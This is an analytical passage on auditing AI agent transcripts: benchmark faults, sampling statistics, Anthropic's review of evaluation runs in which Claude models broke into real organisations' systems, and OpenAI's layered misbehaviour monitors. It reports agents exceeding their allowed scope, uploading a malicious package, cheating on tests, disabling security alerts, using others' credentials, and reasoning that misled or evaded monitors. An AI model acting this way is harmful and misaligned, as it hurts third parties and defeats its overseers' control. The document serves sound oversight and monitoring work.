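Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the tasks of the same benchmark, τ-Bench Airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to it, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy.

The study measured success with a strict score called pass∧5, which estimates how often an agent would succeed at the same task five times out of five. If an agent tries a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, its score for that task with *k* required successes is

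C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The final score is the average over all tasks. For an agent that succeeds in seven of eight attempts, the score is C(7, 5) / C(8, 5) = 21 / 56, or 37.5 per cent, although its ordinary success rate is 87.5 per cent. The strictness suits customer service, where an airline needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time.

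Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They used the transcripts from these tasks to write a set of criteria. Two language models then received the transcripts of failed runs, the airline's policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the benchmark caused the failure. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand.

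The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key required something that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that did not qualify. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. For example, one customer had different names in different records, and a tool meant to upgrade a seat changed only the price. When they excluded the faulty tasks, the average pass∧5 score of 13 agents rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

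These averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6 per cent on the faulty half of the benchmark, since the mean of 1.6 and 40.0 is 20.8. The search was designed to find only faults that made good work fail, because the criteria excluded any run that the benchmark had marked as a success. Some faults that let bad work pass may therefore remain in the 25 tasks that the study kept.

Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis that a team at Amazon had already checked the same 50 tasks. The table compares the Amazon team's results and the two models' results with the final human labels.

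| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks found, of 25 | Sound tasks wrongly flagged, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |

The models missed very few faulty tasks but flagged far too many sound ones, almost half of them in GPT-5's case. A person who checked only the flagged tasks would still have had to review 33 or 35 of the 50, so the models would have saved about a third of the work at most. Their high recall may also be overstated, because the researchers started from the models' results when they made their own labels.

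The two human teams did not agree completely either. They gave the same verdict on 41 tasks, for a kappa of 0.64, compared with the 0.88 that Cemri and colleagues reached after their annotators had discussed and revised the definitions. Whether an instruction is ambiguous is partly a matter of opinion, and people's disagreement about the "right" labels limits how closely any scanner can match them.

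### Whether model judges only move the problem

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that if researchers can't trust an agent's score without reading the logs, and a language model reads the logs for them, they have to decide whether to trust that model. A second model could check the first, but then someone would have to check the second. The method is also expensive, because the model may have to read million-token transcripts several times while the researchers refine their criteria. That money could pay for more runs or more tasks instead.

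They reply that log analysis doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. They think looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. They also argue that judging takes little computation compared with running the agent, because the judge reads the transcript only a few times while the agent has to process its history at every step. Several members of the team work for Transluce, Meridian Labs or Apollo Research, which all develop tools for this kind of analysis, so they have an interest in the answer.

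They are largely right about the cost of computation. In the earlier example of a 100-step run, the agent processed 10.1 million tokens to produce a transcript of 200,000. A judge that reads the transcript once processes about 2 per cent as many tokens as the agent did, and ten readings would add about 20 per cent. The difference is smaller for short runs. After five steps, the agent has processed only three times the length of its transcript, so one reading adds a third. Discounts for reused history also make the agent cheaper relative to the judge.

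Labeling transcripts by hand may well cost more than running the judge. TRAIL's annotators and checkers spent about two hours on each trace, and at that pace 400 transcripts would take about 800 hours. Deciding whether an agent refused a task is much faster than marking every error, but someone has to label the transcripts again for each new question. Kirgis and colleagues say little about this work in their reply.

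The claim that judging is easier than acting holds for some questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the verdicts of three language models with the majority verdict of three people on 200 cases from coding agents. The models agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had used too many resources. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined effect.

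A judge's accuracy also depends on how much of the run it is given to read. *trajectory-judge* (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the customer's request and that reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, because it had no way of seeing the difference. When the judge could read every step and was instructed to check each one, it separated the faulty runs from the correct ones perfectly. The faults were simple and artificial, but the experiment shows why a recall figure means little without the false positive rate.

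The chain of checkers ends when people label a sample of transcripts. They make mistakes too, but their labels show roughly how often the judge is wrong and in which direction, and an analyst can correct for a known error rate. If the judge flags a share *f* of all cases, the estimated true share is

(*f* − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 had a recall of 0.92 and a false positive rate of 0.48. If it flagged 60 per cent of the tasks in a similar benchmark, the estimated share of faulty tasks would be (0.60 − 0.48) / (0.92 − 0.48), or about 27 per cent. A judge that is wrong about many single tasks can still help to estimate this share if it makes the same kinds of mistake on the new tasks as on the labelled ones. The correction does not show which of the flagged tasks are faulty.

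### Using the method on deployed agents

Evaluators choose the tasks, know the correct answers and can run the same task many times. The airline study depended on all three. It started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and the judges then compared each transcript with an answer key. A company whose agent handled a customer's request once has no answer key and no other attempts at that request for comparison.

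Some of the guide's advice on choosing transcripts has the same limitation. A company can easily find runs that were unusually long, produced errors or came close to a limit, but it cannot look for suspiciously quick successes unless it knows which runs succeeded. Complaints, reversed refunds and rejected code changes can substitute for a score, but they arrive late, and only if somebody notices the problem.

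With a written policy, a judge can find some failures without knowing the correct outcome of the task. Kirgis and colleagues also used a judge to find cases in which a customer had talked the agent into breaking the airline's rules. The judge had to identify the relevant rule, check whether the customer had pressed for an exception, and compare the agent's actions with the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass∧5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Both models are old, but a company could run the same check on its own agent's conversations today.

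Human validation is at least as important after deployment. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used conversations generated by a test program to study a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations, while the automatic quality check passed every conversation. The correction formula doesn't help here because, with no flags, no recall and no false positives, it gives zero divided by zero.

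The judge's notes covered many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, 125 had a note of a suspected bug, and 114 of these notes concerned the customer's basket or the confirmation of an order. But the judge could score only whether the agent had understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised the reply, and 113 of the 114 problems were recorded as faults of tone. The quality check did not use these scores. Its developers had designed it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule, so a better model would not have changed the result. Zhang and colleagues worked with small numbers and a single product, but any company that relies on an automatic check could test it in the same way, by having people read some of the conversations it passed.

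They would have to repeat the exercise from time to time because, while an evaluator's set of transcripts stays the same, customers ask new questions and companies change their products, rules and models. Dubois and colleagues advise validating a scanner again whenever the model behind it changes. A change in the agent or its work can also make the old labels unreliable.

Discovering an agent's mistake late also does more harm outside a test. In one of the airline runs that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the agent paid with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the charge. The researchers could discard the run, but an airline would have had to find the customer and return the money.

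## Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests and found that its models had broken into the computers of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had the transcripts, but nobody had examined them closely enough to notice the break-ins.

In each test, Anthropic told a Claude model that it had no internet access and asked it to break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left the internet connection open, and the models attacked real systems they came across online.

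According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began to search its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it had identified all three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them were affected, including four that involved the same organisation.

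### Why nobody had noticed

Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular "could have reviewed evaluation transcripts or network logs more thoroughly". (A network log records a computer's connections to other machines.) Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, reports that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes in real time, but had generally run automated checks on a sample of transcripts after the tests ended. Its more thorough monitoring covered the coding agents that its staff used but not evaluations, and the biggest gap was in evaluations run with outside partners.

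The transcripts were also hard to check. According to Anthropic's alignment assessment, a longer analysis from September 2026, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one run, the model Claude Opus 4.7 took more than 2,000 actions and spent the first 1,800 or so attacking the target it had been given. Someone reading from the start would have read almost seven eighths of the transcript before reaching the real company. In another model's run, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at about the 30th of 1,881 actions.

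Even a reviewer reading the right page could have missed the problem. The agent's job was to attack a company, so she would have expected to see stolen passwords and break-in attempts. Test designers also make fictional companies look realistic. To spot the mistake, she would have had to notice that an address belonged to a machine outside the test.

A network log might have shown this more clearly, but it is unclear whether anyone kept or read one. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, had asked Anthropic whether anyone saw unexpected outgoing traffic before July 23. In a follow-up letter in September, he complained that the company had not answered this question and asked who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He also argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic calls its review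 proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but the company also says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search.

### What a random sample would have found

Anthropic has not said how large its earlier samples were. The calculations below, which are not Anthropic's own, use its published counts to estimate how effective a random sample would have been.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If a reviewer picks a random share *f* of the runs, each affected run has a chance of 1 − *f* of being left out. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the six is therefore about

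1 − (1 − *f*)⁶.

A 1 per cent sample would have about a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including an affected run. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer would need to read 39 per cent of the collection, or about 55,400 runs. That would take about 3,460 eight-hour shifts at half an hour per run, which is the time TRAIL's annotators first spent on each of their shorter traces.

Two of the three incidents occurred in a single run each, and the third occurred in four runs. To reveal all three, a sample would have to contain both of the single runs and at least one of the four. If the sample covers a fraction *f* of all runs, the chance of this is *f*² × [1 − (1 − *f*)⁴], which is much lower than the chance of finding at least one affected run.

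| Share of runs sampled | Number of runs | Chance of including at least one affected run | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 0.0004% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 39.3% | 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 50% | 70,503 | 98% | 23% |
| 97.5% | 137,400 | over 99.9% | 95% |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises an affected run whenever she reads one. If she misses 30 per cent of them, as participants did in the experiments on rare targets, she must read about 79,000 runs instead of 55,400 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

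A reviewer who finds no cases of a problem in a random sample can still estimate an upper limit on how common it is. If a share *p* of all runs is affected, the probability that a random sample of *n* runs contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of the *n* runs is affected, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

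For a clean sample of 1,410 runs, the limit is 3/1,410, or about 1 in 470. Anthropic's collection could still contain up to 300 affected runs, fifty times as many as the company found. By this rule, the reviewer would need about 70,500 clean runs to lower the limit to 1 in 23,500. The exact number in the table is lower, at 55,400, because the rule assumes that the sample is only a small part of the collection.

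Sampling works far better when a problem is common. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Someone who read 11 of the 43 runs, chosen at random, would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the nine.

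Comparing 9 in 43 with 6 in 141,006 gives little indication of how often Claude attacks real systems. BTW Media points out that the runs in Anthropic's review differed in model, date and set-up, so the ratio is not a general failure rate. Many of the runs may have had no working route to the internet.

### Why the directed search was so fast

Anthropic's reviewers were checking whether a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. An agent that goes online leaves traces that a program can find, such as web addresses and the public network addresses of outside machines. The earlier reviewers had no comparable clue, as far as Anthropic has mentioned.

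The incidents were also closely related. Four of the six runs came from one scenario, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Irregular had built the environments for all six. After finding one case, reviewers could check other runs of the same test and then other tests by the same partner, whereas a random sample would be drawn without regard to these connections.

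A later experiment suggests that much of the evidence in the transcripts pointed to a real system. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from that model's run, without the surrounding text, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be probably real. During the run, the model had clearly described the evidence as pointing to a real system only three times, or after about 1 per cent of its actions.

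A search for internet access cannot find an agent that cheats inside a sealed test or deletes files it was told to keep, but a random sample might. An organisation that had searched only for known problems would have had no reason to look for internet access until OpenAI's disclosure.

### The transcripts that the first search missed

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the organisation that had agreed to investigate the incidents, Anthropic's staff found a set that the July search had missed. These runs also had internet access. In one, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. This raised the total from six to seven runs, in four incidents.

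Anthropic says it relied on an "agentic search", in which AI agents look through the records, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. SecurityWeek describes the missed transcripts as a separate batch, so they were probably never among the 141,006. If so, even someone who read every run in the July review would not have found the January incident. Reviewers can calculate coverage only for the records they know about, and Casar listed among the unanswered questions what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered.

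Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to security, training runs and the logs of sub-agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed all of these in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

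People could not have done the second stage by hand, because spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have taken about 19,200 eight-hour shifts. In its description of the scan, Anthropic did not report how many transcripts Claude passed on to human reviewers or how many harmless ones it wrongly singled out.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to measure its recall. A scan that caught only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The test was also fairly easy, because the scan's designers already knew what these incidents looked like. The result covers only serious cases. In a separate check of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found that models had exploited several set-up faults in its closed-off test environments, though without compromising any outside system.

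### Detection lag

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. The detection lag is the time between an event and the responsible organisation learning of it, and excludes the time the organisation then takes to tell anyone else.

| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation learned of it | Detection lag | Public disclosure |
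|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | About 7 months | September 9 |
| Earliest of the three July discoveries | April 2026 | July 24 | About 3 months | July 30 |
| Internal research model | June 2026, according to Casar | July 24 | About 3 to 8 weeks | July 30 |
| Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's test | July 25–28, 2026 | By August 4 | At most 10 days | August 4 |

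Anthropic contacted Irregular and the affected organisations three days after identifying the first three incidents, and published its account three days later. Measuring only the time from discovery to publication gives six days and leaves out the three months before discovery.

Anthropic found the incidents in the first three rows by searching transcripts. It is less clear how the UK AI Security Institute discovered its own case. The table gives the date the institute reported the incident, which is the latest possible discovery date. The short lag may have had more to do with the size of the test than with better monitoring. Nine of the 43 runs were affected, so even a casual look at the results could have been enough to find the problem.

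By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. During the Mythos 5 incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour. Anthropic learned about the package much later, from its review in July.

### When the agent's reasoning misleads the reviewer

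The transcripts were still hard to interpret once Anthropic had found them. In July, the company wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that some of the models' reasoning was biased towards that explanation despite strong evidence against it. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written, and attributes the mistake partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

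An automated monitor had the same difficulty. Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through part of the system it uses to check its internal agents after they have acted. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, so it would probably have missed the incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

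Removing the reasoning does not work in every case. In the incident involving the internal research model, the monitor raised the alarm only because the agent had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. When given only the actions and results, the monitor flagged nothing. A reviewer could have the monitor check each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, but that would nearly double the cost and produce more false alarms.

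Anthropic also tested the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its public products. They would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. Every agent in a security evaluation receives such instructions, so flagging them would be of little use. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in security evaluations because they flag too much.

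### What Anthropic changed

In its first announcement, Anthropic promised to expand its continuous monitoring of evaluation transcripts, improve its investigation tools and check its outside partners more rigorously. By the end of August, it had built a classifier that looks for agents that try to escape a test or unexpectedly obtain internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut detection time from months to seconds. Anthropic reports that its blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but it tested them on cases it already knew about.

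Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker security safeguards to follow several practices. Before each evaluation, partners should confirm that the task can be solved and that the environment has no internet access, unless the test needs it. The prompt should state which systems the agent may touch. During the run, a monitor that has also been told these limits should watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. Telling the monitor the limits addresses a problem the earlier reviewers would have faced, since none of the prompts in the four incidents listed which systems were in scope.

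Alerts help only if people take them seriously, as Anthropic had learned from its training environments, the practice tasks it uses to train its models. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its review system could check them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one the system flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

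In a later research post, Anthropic wrote that it had temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access and was monitoring web-search tests in real time, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

Almost everything known about the review comes from Anthropic. The company has published a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, but not transcripts of the others. METR's investigation should provide an independent account. The two organizations' agreement, announced on September 9, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR. It runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended.

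METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026, so Casar's question about who was supposed to read the network logs still has no public answer. METR released two other publications on Anthropic in the meantime. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a report Anthropic wrote in August. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November 5 report concerns the speed of AI development at the company and is separate from its work on the incidents.

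## OpenAI's automated monitor for its internal coding agents

Anthropic had to search old transcripts because nobody had examined them closely when its tests ran. By then, OpenAI had been using a language model to check the work of its internal coding agents for months. This kind of system is called a monitor, a scanner that runs continuously on agents in use and passes some of their runs to people.

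OpenAI had explained why it wanted to automate this work a year before it described the system. Its *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) dealt with agents that cheat on their tasks, for instance by subverting the tests their code has to pass. People often had to watch the agents' actions to catch the cheating, a strategy that OpenAI said "almost certainly won't scale". The company doubted that anyone could review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. But the agents often stated their plans openly in the chain of thought, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack", so a second language model could read the reasoning and flag the cheating.

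### What the monitor reads and who receives its alerts

OpenAI disclosed the monitor in March 2026. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time, to review the agents' logs. The model received everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and the chain of thought. In the invented sales-report run, it would have received both the instruction not to change the production database and the command that changed it.

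The monitor read each run after the agent had acted, so it could not block the agent's actions. It graded its alerts by severity, and OpenAI reserved the highest level for rare and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which an agent consistently follows a hidden plan. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, moderate alerts went to members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation. The more serious cases reached people within 30 minutes.

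The severity of an incident can be hard to judge. In one case, an automated program asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually began replying with commands, including one to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this was extreme confusion rather than a serious attack, but a reader who saw only the last message would probably have disagreed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes another agent, whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts. The effect was serious, though the agent seems only to have read its instructions too broadly.

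The monitor covered 99.9 per cent of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups that the company had not yet connected to it. If the same percentage applies to runs, up to 20,000 in every 20 million went unchecked.

Critics objected that a model trying to deceive its developers would be unlikely to report another copy of itself. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this concern and had several monitors, including older models, review each run. They argued that the most powerful models were still the best monitors for now, because most of the misbehaviour they had seen came from agents trying too hard to finish their task.

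### The first five months

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that by March, the monitor had operated for five months and covered tens of millions of runs. No real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because OpenAI's staff had provoked misbehaviour to test the system.

"Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, so no more than one run in 20,000 reached people as a moderate alert. If the total was 90 million, the share was one in 90,000. If each alert takes ten minutes to read, 1,000 alerts take about 167 hours, or roughly one working day a week over the five months. At the same pace, reading 20 million runs would take 3.3 million hours.

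The alerts came to about 46 a week, close to the roughly 50 cases a week that Anthropic's system sends to people. The two systems count different things, and the match may be a coincidence, or both companies may have set their thresholds according to how many cases their staff could examine.

These figures do not show how many of the 1,000 alerts were tests, how many of the others concerned real misbehaviour, or how many problems produced no alert. The absence of alerts at the highest level is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would detect such cases. By the rule of three, if a perfect monitor finds nothing in 20 million runs, the true rate is below about 3/20,000,000, or one in 6.7 million, with 95 per cent confidence. If the monitor detects only half of the cases, the limit doubles to one in 3.3 million, and if it detects none, finding nothing places no limit on the rate.

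OpenAI checked recall mainly against cases that employees had reported themselves. The monitor had flagged all of them, along with others. This is a useful minimum test, but employees report only what they notice, and a monitor is likely to detect the same things, such as an agent deleting someone's files. The agent in the sales-report example left behind a working report, so its user would have had little reason to report a problem.

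The number of employee reports also matters. If there were only ten, a monitor with a recall of 74 per cent would flag all ten about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If there were 100 and the monitor flagged them all, the same calculation would suggest a recall of at least 97 per cent, but only for the kinds of problem that employees report.

The OpenAI researcher who announced the system partially answered this criticism by arguing that an agent trying to get past the monitor would first have to work out how, and its chain of thought would probably reveal the plan. That argument has since become weaker. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article from autumn 2026, reports that the company now believes advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals.

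### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

Axelsson (2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. This surprises most people because they overlook the base rate, which is how common the disease is. His paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies the same reasoning to software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. Axelsson concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits how well such software can perform.

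The same problem arises with agents. Suppose that a company's agents complete 10 million runs, of which 100 contain a real problem. Its monitor has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, which sounds very good. The monitor then produces

0.90 × 100 = 90 true alerts and

0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Reading all 10,090 alerts at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours, or 210 eight-hour shifts. Ten minutes may well be too little, since TRAIL's annotators initially spent at least 30 minutes on an average trace. At that pace, reading the alerts would take about 5,000 hours.

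In general, if a share *p* of runs contains a problem, and the monitor has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the share of alerts that are real is

*rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

For half the alerts to be real, *f* has to be about as small as *rp*, which in this example is 0.9 × 1/100,000, or one false alarm in about 111,000 harmless runs. Improving recall barely changes the reviewers' workload. A monitor that found all 100 problems would add ten alerts, whereas halving the false positive rate would save reviewers more than 800 hours.

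OpenAI's monitor must have had a much lower false positive rate than the one in the example, at least for moderate alerts. Even if all 1,000 moderate alerts had been false, the rate would be at most one in 20,000 runs, a twentieth of the rate assumed in the example. A monitor can reach such a low rate by accurately separating harmless runs from harmful ones or by ignoring every doubtful case, and the number of alerts alone is not enough to tell which happened.

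### What a stricter threshold or a second model costs

A company can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the monitor raises an alert, but the monitor will then miss some real problems. Alternatively, it can have a second, more expensive model re-examine the runs that the first flagged. The table compares these options for the same 10 million runs and 100 real problems, again assuming ten minutes of reading per alert.

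| Set-up | Real problems that reach people | False alerts that reach people | Hours of reading | Runs the second model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, as above | 90 | 10,000 | 1,680 | none |
| Same monitor, stricter threshold | 70 | 1,000 | 178 | none |
| Same monitor, then a second model | 81 | 200 | 47 | 10,090 |
| Looser first monitor, then the same second model | 89 | 200 | 48 | about 200,000 |

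The values in this example are invented. The stricter threshold has a recall of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent. The second model confirms 90 per cent of the real problems it receives and 2 per cent of the first monitor's 10,000 false alarms. It can only discard alerts, so it never recovers a problem that the first monitor missed. The first monitor's recall is also 90 per cent, so the overall recall is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent.

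In the last row, the first monitor flags 99 per cent of the real problems and 2 per cent of the harmless runs. Most of the extra false alarms are easy to dismiss, and the example assumes the second model rejects them all. People receive almost the same number of alerts as in the row above but see eight more real problems.

The better recall requires more computation. If the second model uses 100 times as much computation per run as the first, having it read 10,090 runs increases the total computation for monitoring by about a tenth, and having it read 200,000 triples the total. The figures could also be too optimistic, because a run that misleads one language model may mislead another, particularly if both come from the same company and were trained on similar data.

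### The runs that no monitor received

A monitor cannot catch problems in runs it never receives. Diario TI reported that the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active. The 99.9 per cent figure that OpenAI had reported in March was for coding traffic, so it did not show this gap. Anthropic's more thorough monitoring had also left out evaluations.

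OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model also failed during limited internal use, in ways that the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and restored it on a limited basis after adding monitoring of whole runs, among other changes.

In August, OpenAI began requiring stronger monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that classifiers identify suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, and that an alert is due within 30 minutes. Mint's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters the company's measures were "by no means sufficient" given how quickly models were improving.

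The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks that summer testing the monitoring system as it was before July 21. They estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also confirmed that agents could, in principle, evade the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. Diario TI adds that METR corrected its statement on October 29 because one fix was still under way.

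Coverage limits the share of problems the monitor can detect. If problems are spread evenly and the monitor detects 90 per cent of those it receives, coverage of 75 to 94 per cent means it detects only 68 to 85 per cent of all problems.

| Period | Activity covered | Share covered | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Internal coding agents | 99.9% | OpenAI |
| Before July 21 | Internal agents using models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 | About 75–94% eligible | METR and Redwood Research |
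| Late October | Internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | All | OpenAI |
| Late October | Training by reinforcement learning and evaluations, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | All | OpenAI |
| Late October | Other work with models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking | Most | OpenAI |
| November 18 | Internal deployments that use tools | All | OpenAI |

The first two rows are consistent, since the second concerns newer models and a later version of the system. They suggest that a company needs to measure coverage again after its models and tools change. The October figures come from The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* and matches the company's aim, adopted after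 the summer, of monitoring all work in which its models have tools. No outside organisation appears to have checked the October or November figures.

### Four layers of checks

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a monitor with several stages. Each stage costs more than the one before and examines fewer cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how the stages work.

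The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity, rather than its text, for suspicious patterns. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms, as the looser monitor in the table does. To find problems the probes miss, OpenAI also sends on a random 5 per cent of the activity they have not flagged.

If the probes miss 20 real problems, the random sample will contain one of them on average, with a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one. Each missed problem in the sample represents about 20 in all traffic, so the sample can be used to estimate how many problems the probes miss, provided that the next layer recognises the ones it receives.

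Internal Codex traffic and the training of the most advanced models go directly to the second layer, bypassing the probes. In that layer, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use and checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

If this reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's earlier history, look up the purpose of an evaluation and run code in a sandbox to examine the evidence. One version looks for security incidents that need a quick response, such as an escape from a sandbox. Another looks for behaviour that researchers may want to study even if it poses no immediate danger.

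For sensitive work, including internal use of Codex, the fourth layer compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs. Because these logs don't depend on the agent's account, the comparison could help with a weakness Anthropic found in its own monitor, which had accepted an agent's mistaken claims that its surroundings were simulated.

OpenAI now tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, according to Diario TI. This is a harder test than comparing alerts with employees' reports. Monitors based on the model GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI notes that it wrote the monitor's instructions to suit Sol. The company did not publish the detection rates, so outsiders still cannot repeat the calculation above with real values.

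In *How we measure alignment*, published in December, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that it may have to watch agents for a long time before seeing a rare failure. Its researchers also use agents differently from other people, so the monitoring results may not apply elsewhere. For these reasons, OpenAI also has auditing agents provoke failures, changing the task after each attempt. The auditing agents have found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task, much as the agent in the invented sales-report run did.

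### Who receives an alert at night

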